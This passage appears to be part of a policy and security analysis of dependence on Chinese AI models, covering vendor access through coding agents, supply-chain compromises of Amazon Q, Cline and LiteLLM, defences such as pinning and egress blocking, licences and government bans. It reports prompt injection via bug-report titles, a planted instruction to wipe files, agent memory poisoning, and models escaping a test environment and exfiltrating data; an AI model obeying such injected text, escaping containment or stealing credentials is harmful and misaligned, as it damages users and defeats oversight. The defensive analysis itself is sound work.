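The argument's second premise, that a self-hosted model gives its maker no ongoing access, is therefore still true of DeepSeek in this case. If the firm had instead used Alibaba's Qwen weights with Alibaba's own coding agent, the premise would offer little reassurance, because Alibaba could use the agent to read and change things it could not reach through the weights.

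The agent has narrower permissions on the laptop than antivirus software. It normally runs outside the kernel with the permissions of the developer who started it, so unlike Kaspersky's program, it cannot load a driver, read another user's protected files or easily switch off the security software.

But a developer's own account contains most of what a thief would want, including source code and the keys to the firm's servers and cloud services. An agent with those keys can change or delete things on machines where nobody installed it. Antivirus software could steal the keys too, but it doesn't normally use them, so the firm might notice if it did. A harmful command from an agent is much harder to spot because the agent runs hundreds of legitimate ones every day.

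Many agents ask the user's permission before they act. By default, Alibaba's agent, Qwen Code, requires approval before it edits a file or runs a shell command, according to Qwen's settings page, though a mode called "yolo" approves everything. These prompts restrain the model but not the agent's maker, which could remove them through an update because the agent's own software displays them.

### Compromised releases in 2025 and 2026

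In July 2025, an outsider put malicious instructions into Amazon Q, an AI assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token, a kind of password for programs, that had more permissions than it needed. The outsider used the token to add code to the assistant's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically shipped that code to customers. The code included a plain-English instruction for the AI to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running.

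Amazon's bulletin does not give the number of customers who received the release. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to July 13, the release to July 17 and the discovery to July 23. The malicious text was therefore in a public repository for ten days before its discovery, which suggests that publishing source code does not ensure that anyone reads it.

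The coding agent Cline had a similar problem in February 2026, caused partly by an AI agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports and let it run shell commands. Anyone could file a report, so an attacker could hide commands in its title. The sorting job also shared a cache with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill that cache with malicious files, wait for the build process to load them, and take the tokens Cline used for publishing.

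The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this flaw on January 1. Cline did nothing until he went public on February 9, then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes. But its staff deleted the wrong token, and on February 17 an outsider used the one they had missed to publish a new release. It was identical to the last except for one added line, which installed another AI agent called OpenClaw. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the release did little harm. It was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security firm StepSecurity that users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

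The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 was much more serious. LiteLLM is a software package that gives programs a single interface to many AI models, and many agent frameworks include it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used while building its software. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and the company believes this gave them access to its publishing account. They uploaded two releases containing malware that searched each computer for passwords, server keys and cloud credentials, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. In the second release, the malware ran even if no program on the computer used LiteLLM.

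The research company FutureSearch was the first to report the malware, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Its report reached the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software, 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total exposure of two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. An outside analysis described by the programmer Simon Willison in *22 posts tagged “supply-chain”* (2026) found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures probably deserve more weight, since it runs the registry. But download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

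PyPI compared the bad downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations took whatever version was newest. The lower figures would imply about 60 percent. On either estimate, a large share of users had let whoever controlled LiteLLM's account put new code on their machines immediately.

### Outsiders and suppliers

In these three incidents, outsiders took over a supplier's channel, and the supplier closed it after discovering the problem. The incidents are evidence about security and about what the channel can do, but not about the supplier's intentions. For hours or days, the attackers had a power that the supplier always has and can use without stealing anything.

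Suppliers who themselves act harmfully are easiest to find among plugins, because almost anyone can publish one. Matsuoka describes a study that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. One actor was responsible for just over half of them and imitated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda examined 18 attacks on open-source software from 2024 and 2025. According to Willison, he attributed five to phishing, about five to stolen credentials, four to flawed automation and one to an expired domain name. In the other three, a maintainer had given control to someone who turned out to be untrustworthy. Users can't distinguish such a handover from a good supplier turning bad, because the updates still come from the right account.

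None of these cases involves an established company deliberately attacking its customers. Kaspersky's switch to UltraAV is the clearest example of a large supplier using its own update channel to install something its customers had not requested, apparently without hostile intent.

### Tools from the makers of Chinese models

Qwen Code checks for updates and installs them at startup unless the user turns this off, according to Qwen. It also collects usage statistics by default, which Qwen's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* calls anonymous and optional. An administrator can set both options for everyone on a machine, and individual users cannot override them in their own settings files.

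Moonshot's agent, Kimi Code, also checks for updates and can install them in the background. Kimi's *Environment variables* lists a switch that turns this off and another for telemetry. Telemetry is on in the sample file in Kimi's *Configuration files*. The agent gets its list of available plugins from Moonshot's server, but a company can substitute its own list. If a developer signs in to a Kimi account and does not choose another service, the agent first tries to fetch web pages through Moonshot. Moonshot could then learn which pages the agent reads, even if the model runs on the developer's own server.

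These are the companies' own descriptions, and a test of ByteDance's code editor, Trae, suggests that such descriptions can mislead. The security company Unit 221B recorded the traffic of an early 2025 version on a Mac and described the results in *Unveiling Trae*. The editor connected to ByteDance's servers about every 30 seconds, even when nobody was using it, and identified the computer with a code that survived reinstallation. It also downloaded settings that let ByteDance switch features on or off without an update, so the program's behavior could change even if a customer blocked new versions.

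Unit 221B saw the full contents of open files passing between parts of the program on the computer. It could not tell whether any of this reached ByteDance, because the outgoing data was compressed or encrypted.

In July 2025, another tester found that a later version of Trae still contacted ByteDance around 500 times in seven minutes after he had switched telemetry off. Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code* reports that ByteDance then changed the wording beside the switch to say it covered only the part of the program derived from Microsoft's editor. That may be true, but a user who turned off a setting called telemetry was unlikely to know it.

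The version of Trae that Unit 221B examined offered only American models, Claude and GPT-4o. An official who worried only about a model's origin would have approved Trae and objected to an offline copy of Qwen, even though ByteDance had ongoing access to Trae's users and Alibaba had no access to users of the offline copy.

Tools from outside China also have automatic updates and telemetry. Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, checks for a new version every day, offers to install it at the next launch and sends telemetry by default. Mistral strongly recommends leaving the checks on to get the latest fixes. OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks* describes a more limited default: one daily request that reveals only the version, operating system and type of processor, with feature statistics off unless the user turns them on. The main difference between Alibaba's agent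 and Mistral's, as between Kaspersky and CrowdStrike, is which government can give the supplier orders.

### What the defences would have stopped

The table applies four defences to the three incidents, on the assumption that Amazon's malicious code had worked.

| Defence | Amazon Q | Cline | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an older, fixed version | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| Waiting three days before updating | Too short, since discovery took six days | Effective | Effective |
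| Refusing releases without proof of origin | Ineffective, since the release was official | Effective, if Cline had offered such proof | Effective, if LiteLLM had offered such proof |
| Blocking outbound traffic | Would have protected cloud resources but not local files | Would have stopped the installation of OpenClaw | Would have stopped the theft |

Pinning software to a fixed version takes little effort at first. A lock file lists every package a program needs along with its hash, and the installer rejects anything else. LiteLLM reports that users of its official server image escaped the attack because the image pinned its packages. Pinning only the version number gives weaker protection, because someone with a stolen token might add a new file to an old release. Willison reports that in July 2026 PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, though it knew of no attack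 that had used this method.

Pinning a version also keeps any flaws later found in it. In June 2026, Amazon disclosed that software behind the Amazon Q plugins could run commands hidden in a malicious project after the user agreed to trust the project. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists all versions before 1.65.0 as affected. A company that had responded to the 2025 incident by refusing all later Amazon updates would have kept this flaw. Someone therefore has to follow security notices and decide, for each package, whether the old or new version is more dangerous.

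A cooldown makes that decision automatic. The installer ignores any release newer than, for example, three days, which gives researchers time to find malware. Most major package managers now support this at no charge. PyPI warns that a cooldown also delays urgent fixes, and notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate exempt security fixes by default. Because the method relies on somebody finding the problem while everyone else waits, it works against a thief whose malware starts stealing passwords at once. But a supplier acting deliberately could write code that does nothing for a month, or put a change into a genuine security fix that customers are eager to install.

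Signatures and proofs of origin can help users detect releases that didn't come from the supplier, but they don't protect against the supplier itself. PyPI can publish a signed record linking a package to its source code and the automated process that built it. The attackers uploaded the bad LiteLLM releases directly, so they would have lacked this record. Cline and LiteLLM both adopted this kind of publishing afterwards. This takes little effort from users, but it only helps if their installer rejects releases without a record.

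Google goes further and rebuilds popular packages from their source code to see whether the result matches what users download. By July 2025 it had done this for about 9,500 packages, according to Willison. British inspectors in Banbury attempted the same check on Huawei's equipment for years. Even if the two match, the source code itself may be harmful.

A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it has approved. Developers install from the mirror, so a registry or supplier cannot send them anything new directly. Somebody has to run the mirror and review what goes into it. A mirror that automatically copies each new release saves bandwidth but provides little security. A mirror is also one more program that can have flaws. According to Matsuoka, OpenAI's models began their July 2026 breakout from a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal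 package mirror, and went on to attack Hugging Face.

Blocking outbound traffic is the strongest of the four defences against a supplier who wants to read data. When Masaryk University's cybersecurity team passed on the NÚKIB warning about DeepSeek, it added that even a local model can send web requests unless the network prevents it. The requests actually come from the software around the model, but the advice is sound. Matsuoka lists five things a data theft needs: access to a secret, a trigger, the authority to act, a way out, and someone to receive the data. Removing the way out prevents the theft even if the agent, the plugin and the model are all malicious.

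Listing the few addresses an agent may contact is safer than banning suspicious ones. The LiteLLM malware used an address that looked legitimate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face sent data through ordinary file-sharing and text-sharing sites, switching to another whenever one failed. Data can still leak through any permitted address. For example, an agent allowed to use a search engine can put a password in a query.

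A full network block makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer read online documentation, install a missing package or use a remote tool server. It also stops automatic updates, so staff have to bring in security fixes by hand. The agent can still damage the machine it runs on. To limit the harm, a company can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area that is discarded after each task, and keep backups the agent cannot reach.

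Sandboxes seem to work well when people use them. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which a single message made OpenClaw agents store malicious instructions in their startup files and pass them on to other agents. A temporary sandbox reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while the most specific written warning to the model reduced it only from 65 to 37 percent. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations in the same study had the sandbox turned on.

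A company worried mainly about Alibaba can take a simpler measure than any of these by running the Qwen weights with another supplier's agent, though it must then trust that supplier instead. If the company has no staff to review updates, accepting them automatically from a supplier it trusts may be safer than pinning everything and never checking for updates.

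## New model releases as a source of dependence

A company that pins the version of every program around its model can also keep the same model for as long as it likes. It will probably want a newer one eventually. The old weights will work as well as they did before, but other models improve, and the company's competitors can download those.

Firms usually switch models to get better ability or a lower price. In July 2026 Andy Fang, co-founder and chief technology officer of the delivery company DoorDash, said that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to Fortune (2026). Security can be another reason. American government testers had much less success hijacking agents that ran GLM-5.2 than agents that ran DeepSeek's models the year before, so a firm whose agents read outside email might well want to replace an old DeepSeek model.

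Old models can also become harder to run. The programmers who maintain inference programs such as vLLM tend to concentrate on recent models, and a later version may run an old model badly or not at all. A company could keep an old version of vLLM for its old model, but it would also keep that version's security flaws. Customers of a hosting company may have to move sooner, as Baseten's customers did when it closed its shared DeepSeek-V3.1 service.

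### The slow channel

For a hospital, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its successor is much like installing a software update. The hospital gets everything DeepSeek changed between the two models at once, whether that is better reasoning, a new political bias or a backdoor. A hospital that adopts every release gives DeepSeek a regular opportunity to change what runs on the hospital's own server.

New model releases are a slow channel because a new version changes nothing on the user's machines until the user decides to install it. An automatic channel such as Kaspersky's does not require that decision.

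The delay is useful to the hospital because its staff can run both models on a thousand old cases and compare the answers before any doctor relies on the new one. They can also wait a few months to see what other users of the new model find. If the new model disappoints them, they can keep using the old one, which is still on the disk.

But the hospital benefits only if someone does this work. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Even a careful comparison could easily miss a backdoor.

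A new model can also bring new code. The Transformers library instructions on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* turn on "trust_remote_code", so anyone who follows them runs Moonshot's code as well as its weights. A user who doesn't specify a fixed version can then receive changes to that code automatically, even if new weights arrive only once a year.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

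The House committees' report of November 2026 contains some of the best public evidence on how hard it is to stop using a Chinese model. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in April, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb told the House committees investigating its use of Chinese AI that it had no commercial agreement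 with any Chinese developer and had not paid one. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families for "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, but replacing a model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

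$5,000 is very little for a company of DoorDash's size, so the figure of 25 is better evidence that its engineers experiment freely than that it depends on any one model family. DoorDash also mixes suppliers within a single tool, its AI code reviewer, which sent simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery. Because DoorDash is under investigation, it has an interest in saying that it could leave easily, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested its estimates. The six-month figure is more credible because it was awkward for DoorDash to admit.

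In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warn that replacing models built into other products "can take months of work". DoorDash's evidence supports that estimate for its hardest case, but not the comparison with rip and replace, which is unfinished after six years.

Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own brand. The public learned about the Moonshot base only after an independent developer identified it.

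### What derivatives inherit

Composer 2 is a derivative model, which means that Anysphere took someone else's weights and trained them further. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining, in which a model learns from more text, followed by reinforcement learning, which produced a model with 1.04 trillion weights. Anysphere avoided the much larger cost of training a general model from scratch.

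A derivative keeps whatever the further training did not change, including most of the original's general knowledge and possibly its biases and security flaws. Fedasiuk warns that companies building on Chinese models without independent checks inherit any backdoors. Anysphere's own training might weaken a backdoor without removing it, as happened in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

Building Composer 2 on a Kimi model doesn't give Moonshot access to Cursor's users, and those users don't automatically get Moonshot's fixes. If Moonshot fixed a flaw in its next Kimi model, Composer 2 would keep the flaw until Anysphere corrected it or rebuilt Composer 2 on the new version.

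A bank that pays for Cursor is less able than Anysphere to check any of this. It doesn't have Composer 2's weights to compare with Kimi's, and it may not know that it should compare them. The chairmen are right that such models are harder to trace than radios on a tower.

Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Both figures are better evidence of interest than of dependence, because many derivatives are probably experiments that nobody uses and download counts are a poor measure of use.

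Anysphere began to move away from Kimi within months. Its next model, Composer 2.5, still had a Kimi base, but by June the company was training a model from scratch with computing power from xAI, according to NextBigFuture's *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026). In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). Most companies that build on Chinese models have no partner with that much hardware, so they would have to find another downloadable base and repeat their own training on it.

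### New licences and closed models

A maker cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, but it can attach new conditions to the next release. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, added only a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). A year later, its licence for K3 required any business that sells access to the model to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

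Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. If Airbnb switched to K3, its summaries of support calls would probably count as internal use as long as only its staff saw them, but its assistant for guests would not. Airbnb could probably still run the assistant without a separate agreement, because the licence treats a finished product differently from the sale of access to a model. It would, however, have to display "Kimi K3" to guests.

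Other Chinese developers have chosen different terms. The table draws on a comparison in 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) and on two articles about Alibaba's models, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that allow almost any use.

| Model | Developer | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Separate agreement for businesses that sell access to the model, above $20 million in yearly revenue |
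| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Separate licence for those businesses and for some AI assistants, above $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | Not published |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | A $20 million revenue threshold, where the earlier M2.7 barred all commercial use |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | MIT |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | MIT |

Some vendors have made their terms stricter, but MiniMax relaxed its own. A company that dislikes Moonshot's conditions can use DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek did raise the peak-hour price of its hosted service by 350 percent, but a hospital that runs its own copy doesn't pay that price.

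A developer can also hold back part of a model. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and lacks the million-token input option. A company cannot use the published weights to read scanned invoices, for example.

Moonshot's terms with cloud companies could eventually give it access to customers' data as well as revenue. It is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3, and the parties have not settled what usage data it would receive, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Billing totals would reveal little about any one customer, but if a cloud company agreed to hand over customers' questions, the contract would restore the ability to read them that Moonshot gave up when it published the weights. A company running K3 on its own servers would not be affected.

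### Possible restrictions from Beijing

The Chinese government could stop releases altogether. In July 2026 three people familiar with the talks said officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks covered closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system that would bar the most sensitive models from public release or keep them in the country.

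Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, less than three weeks after that report. Webster concludes that officials did not see the release as an unacceptable risk. He has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but thinks it has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

If it did stop them, Airbnb's assistant would still answer its 80,000 messages the next day as before. New users could probably still get the existing models too, since Fedasiuk notes that Qwen and DeepSeek are available from dozens of mirrors and third-party platforms. Users would lose the next model, which matters more to some than to others. A company that summarises support calls might not miss it for years, while one that sells a coding tool could fall behind its competitors in a few months.

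### The risk of repeated adoption

Each new release is another chance to install something harmful. If every release has the same probability p of containing hidden harm, and the releases are independent, the chance of meeting at least one harmful release in n adoptions is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5 percent and a company adopts eight releases over several years, the chance that all eight are clean is 0.995^8, or about 96.1 percent, so the chance that at least one is harmful is about 3.9 percent. The 0.5 percent is invented for illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real value. If the company's tests caught half of the harmful releases before installation, the chance of installing at least one would fall to about 2 percent.

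Successive models from one developer are probably not independent, because the same engineers may reuse the same training data, and the same government can give them orders. A developer that planted nothing in its last model probably planted nothing in this one. If each of the eight releases has a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful lies between 0.5 and 4 percent. It is 0.5 percent, however many the company adopts, if the releases are either all clean or all harmful, and 4 percent if at most one of them can be harmful.

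That chance might rise, though. A developer, or an intelligence agency directing it, would have more to gain from a backdoor once thousands of American companies used its models, or during a crisis over Taiwan. If the harm affected every version in the series, going back to the previous one would not help.

Using many suppliers has a drawback here too. On the same assumptions, a company that uses 25 model families, as DoorDash does, would have about a 12 percent chance that at least one is harmful. But it would depend less on each family, and a harmful one could affect only the jobs the company gave it.

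### Leverage and market power

Whether a supplier can use dependence as a threat depends largely on how long the product stays useful without the supplier and how long the customer needs to replace it. Britain gave its phone companies seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, and during that time they still needed patches and spare parts. DoorDash's slowest replacement would take up to six months, and the old model would keep working throughout. If Alibaba threatened to withhold its next release, DoorDash could start looking for another supplier.

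On this evidence, American companies' dependence on Chinese models mostly reflects ordinary market power. Moonshot can charge for K3 because K3 is good, and customers who find it too expensive can use another model. The large American cloud platforms already offer Claude, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi side by side, as 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) points out, and customers can switch by task and price. Moonshot also needs the cloud companies. It had so little computing power of its own that it paused new sign-ups when K3 launched.

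But several of these alternatives are Chinese. Competition between DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot protects customers from a greedy developer, but Beijing could order all three at once to stop releasing models. Sharma describes how Ethiopia, which had relied on the Chinese company ZTE for its telecom network, recovered some bargaining power by splitting the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. That might get Ethiopia a better price, but it would help little in a dispute with the Chinese government. The House committees found that the best American open-weight model placed only tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Companies cut off from new Chinese releases would have to accept a weaker downloadable model, at least for a time, or pay more for a closed American one.

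Beijing could probably make a threat to withhold new releases work only once, because customers who lost access would switch to other models and many would not come back. CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption gives the Communist Party leverage even if Beijing does nothing. Political bias and security flaws do spread that way, but leverage requires something to withhold, and once customers have downloaded the weights, that is mainly the next release.

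Sharma calls today's dependency "shallow" because a ministry can still switch by retraining on an American model next quarter, but she would worry if customised models, tools and trained engineers built up around Chinese models faster than users could move them. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so some people in China evidently hope for this. Hardware could add to the dependency. DeepSeek designed one model's data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, although moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days.

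Market power could also restore a vendor's ongoing access. If Alibaba again kept its best model closed, as it did with Qwen3.7-Max, and Airbnb decided it could not compete without that model, Airbnb would have to send its guests' messages to servers that Alibaba controls or to a host that Alibaba had licensed. If it chose Alibaba's own service, Alibaba would gain all three powers over the assistant, none of which it has over the copies of Qwen that Airbnb runs now.

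## How rules separate hosted services from self-hosted models

Few governments' rules on Chinese AI distinguish between models that run on the developer's servers and models that run on the user's own. The Czech Republic makes this distinction most clearly.

### The Czech exemption

The Czech cyber agency's July 2025 warning about DeepSeek applies to devices that can reach the country's most important information systems. It requires organisations under the cyber security law to rate the threat as high in their risk analyses and take suitable measures, but it does not ban DeepSeek. A government resolution of July 9 goes further and bans the company's products from state-owned devices. Ministries had 30 days to comply (NÚKIB, 2025).

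Both texts exempt DeepSeek's open-source language models if three conditions hold:

- The "entire source code" is "publicly available and analysable".
- The model runs locally.
- It has no ability to communicate with servers that DeepSeek or its affiliates use.

Meeting the condition about servers depends on what the model's environment allows, not on DeepSeek's promises. The US Commerce Department reasoned similarly when it refused to rely on Kaspersky's internal data policies. A ministry can meet the condition with a firewall, and an auditor can check compliance in an afternoon.

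The source code condition is harder to apply. An open-weight release usually doesn't include all the programs that produced the weights. If "entire source code" includes those programs, probably no DeepSeek model qualifies for the exemption. NÚKIB wrote the exemption specifically for DeepSeek's models, so it can hardly have intended that. It more likely meant the code needed to run them. A ministry could then meet the condition easily but would gain little from it, because that code reveals little about how the model will answer. The condition seems to come from ordinary open-source software, where it makes good sense.

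The exemption also leaves ways for DeepSeek's changes to reach a ministry. Suppose the ministry blocks DeepSeek's addresses but lets its server reach Hugging Face, an American company, and has turned on the setting that fetches new code whenever the model loads. DeepSeek could then send code to the ministry through Hugging Face's servers, though a strict auditor might say that DeepSeek "uses" those servers too. Staff who brought in every new DeepSeek model on a USB stick would meet all three conditions while regularly installing whatever DeepSeek had changed. It is also unclear whether a copy on a Czech cloud company's computers runs "locally".

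Much of NÚKIB's warning concerns Chinese law, including companies' duties to assist intelligence work and to host Communist Party organisations. The agency also objects to the censorship in DeepSeek's products, but expressly presents this as an addition to its justification for the warning. Chinese law applies to DeepSeek wherever its model runs, yet the agency exempted local copies. In effect, it treated Chinese jurisdiction as a serious threat when the product also had a connection to the company. This is very close to the argument's third premise, that a precedent carries over only where its source of leverage is present.

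One of the laws might still affect a local copy. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws within two days to the industry ministry, which passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security. The makers may not disclose the flaws to foreigners. If these rules apply to the code DeepSeek publishes alongside its weights, Chinese intelligence could learn of a flaw in that code before the Czech ministry running it does.

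### From banning an app to banning a developer

By April 2025, NÚKIB had counted ten countries and territories with measures against DeepSeek. Most of these measures were restrictions on officials' devices. The rules below differ in how they treat a DeepSeek model running on a government's own server.

| Rule | What it covers | Self-hosted DeepSeek weights |
|---|---|---|
| Czech warning and resolution, July 2025 | Products, apps, websites and API | Exempt, on conditions |
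| Australian government direction, February 2025 | "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" | Unclear |
| New York State ban, February 2025 | The DeepSeek app on state-managed devices and networks | Apparently not covered |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1532 | AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and certain other companies | Covered |
| Same act, section 6604 | A "covered application" on intelligence agencies' systems | Unclear |
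| US Homeland Security order, July 2026 | DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built with them | Almost certainly covered |

An Australian official who put DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server might well be using a DeepSeek product, but would not be using an application or a web service. The early bans probably leave such cases open because governments wrote them with an app in mind that had just become popular and sent data to China.

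American defence law is broader. Section 1532 of the defence act passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarises the definition, which depends on who developed the AI, not where it runs. The ban therefore covers an offline copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at an air base as well as the phone app. The definition also includes AI from companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

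Defence contractors cannot use covered AI in their Pentagon work, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. An aerospace company could apparently still run an offline DeepSeek model for unrelated commercial work. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* describes a separate ban for intelligence agencies in the same act. The ban uses the term "covered application", which fits an app or a website better than a file of model weights. Congress may not have intended a difference, but lawyers at an intelligence agency would have more room than Pentagon lawyers to argue that an offline copy is allowed, even though leaks would be no worse at the Pentagon.

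Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the ban on covered AI with section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which restricted federal purchases of Huawei equipment. Section 889 exempts telecom equipment that cannot route or redirect users' data or make its contents visible, so Congress objected only to Huawei components in a position to do harm. The exemption depends on the equipment's access to data, however, not on whether Huawei can access the equipment. A language model would not qualify even on an isolated server, since it processes everything its users give it.

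### The Homeland Security order

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That probably includes a note-taking program that contains a retrained DeepSeek model. Under section 1532, the program's maker might argue that DeepSeek did not develop the retrained version, much as the Justice Department argued that ByteDance did not develop the current TikTok algorithm.

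DHS's reasons are mostly about the hosted service. The order refers to DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data the company collects when users open an account, the prompts they type into its apps, and security flaws in its iPhone app. The order's footnotes cite the company's privacy policy and an outside analysis of that app, among other sources. The case against downloaded weights is mainly one sentence, which states that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, also lists data transfers to China and potential malware among the department's concerns.

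That is weak support for removing an offline model, but a flat ban has practical advantages. To apply an exemption like the Czech one, someone would have to check each agency's installation, including the software around the model, and check it again after every change. The government also loses little by using another supplier. Agencies with a strong reason to keep a DeepSeek product could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. The signed order is dated July 24. If the 60 days ran from then, they ended about four weeks before the public notice appeared.

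The order's narrowness is harder to defend, because it applies to an offline copy of a DeepSeek model but not to the hosted services of Moonshot or Alibaba, which can read what their users type. Representative Moolenaar wants to close that gap with his No Adversarial AI Act, which he says would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The proposal has exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. It would make the rules more consistent by extending the test based on who developed a model, but it would not add a test based on vendor access.

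As a result, the same model file on an offline server has a different legal status in different offices. A Czech ministry may use it if the source code condition is interpreted leniently. The US Treasury Department must remove it unless it has an exception, and an Air Force contractor may not use it on Air Force work. A bank in Chicago may use it because the DHS order does not restrict private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

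### Older code in connected cars

The January 2025 American connected-vehicle rule does test for ongoing access. Remler cites it in Just Security as a precedent for restricting Chinese AI. From the 2027 model year, carmakers may not sell vehicles in the United States that use software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction for automated driving or for the car's connections with the outside world. The rule has two exceptions that Remler doesn't discuss.

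One exception lets carmakers keep software that a Chinese company supplied before March 17, 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction maintains or alters it after that date. Suppose a carmaker in Michigan bought the code for its cars' internet connection from a firm in Shanghai in 2024. If the carmaker's own engineers take over maintenance, the code stays legal. If the Shanghai firm sends a single patch in 2027, the exception no longer applies. The code's origin and the Chinese laws governing the firm are the same in both cases, so the exception depends on whether the firm can still change the code.

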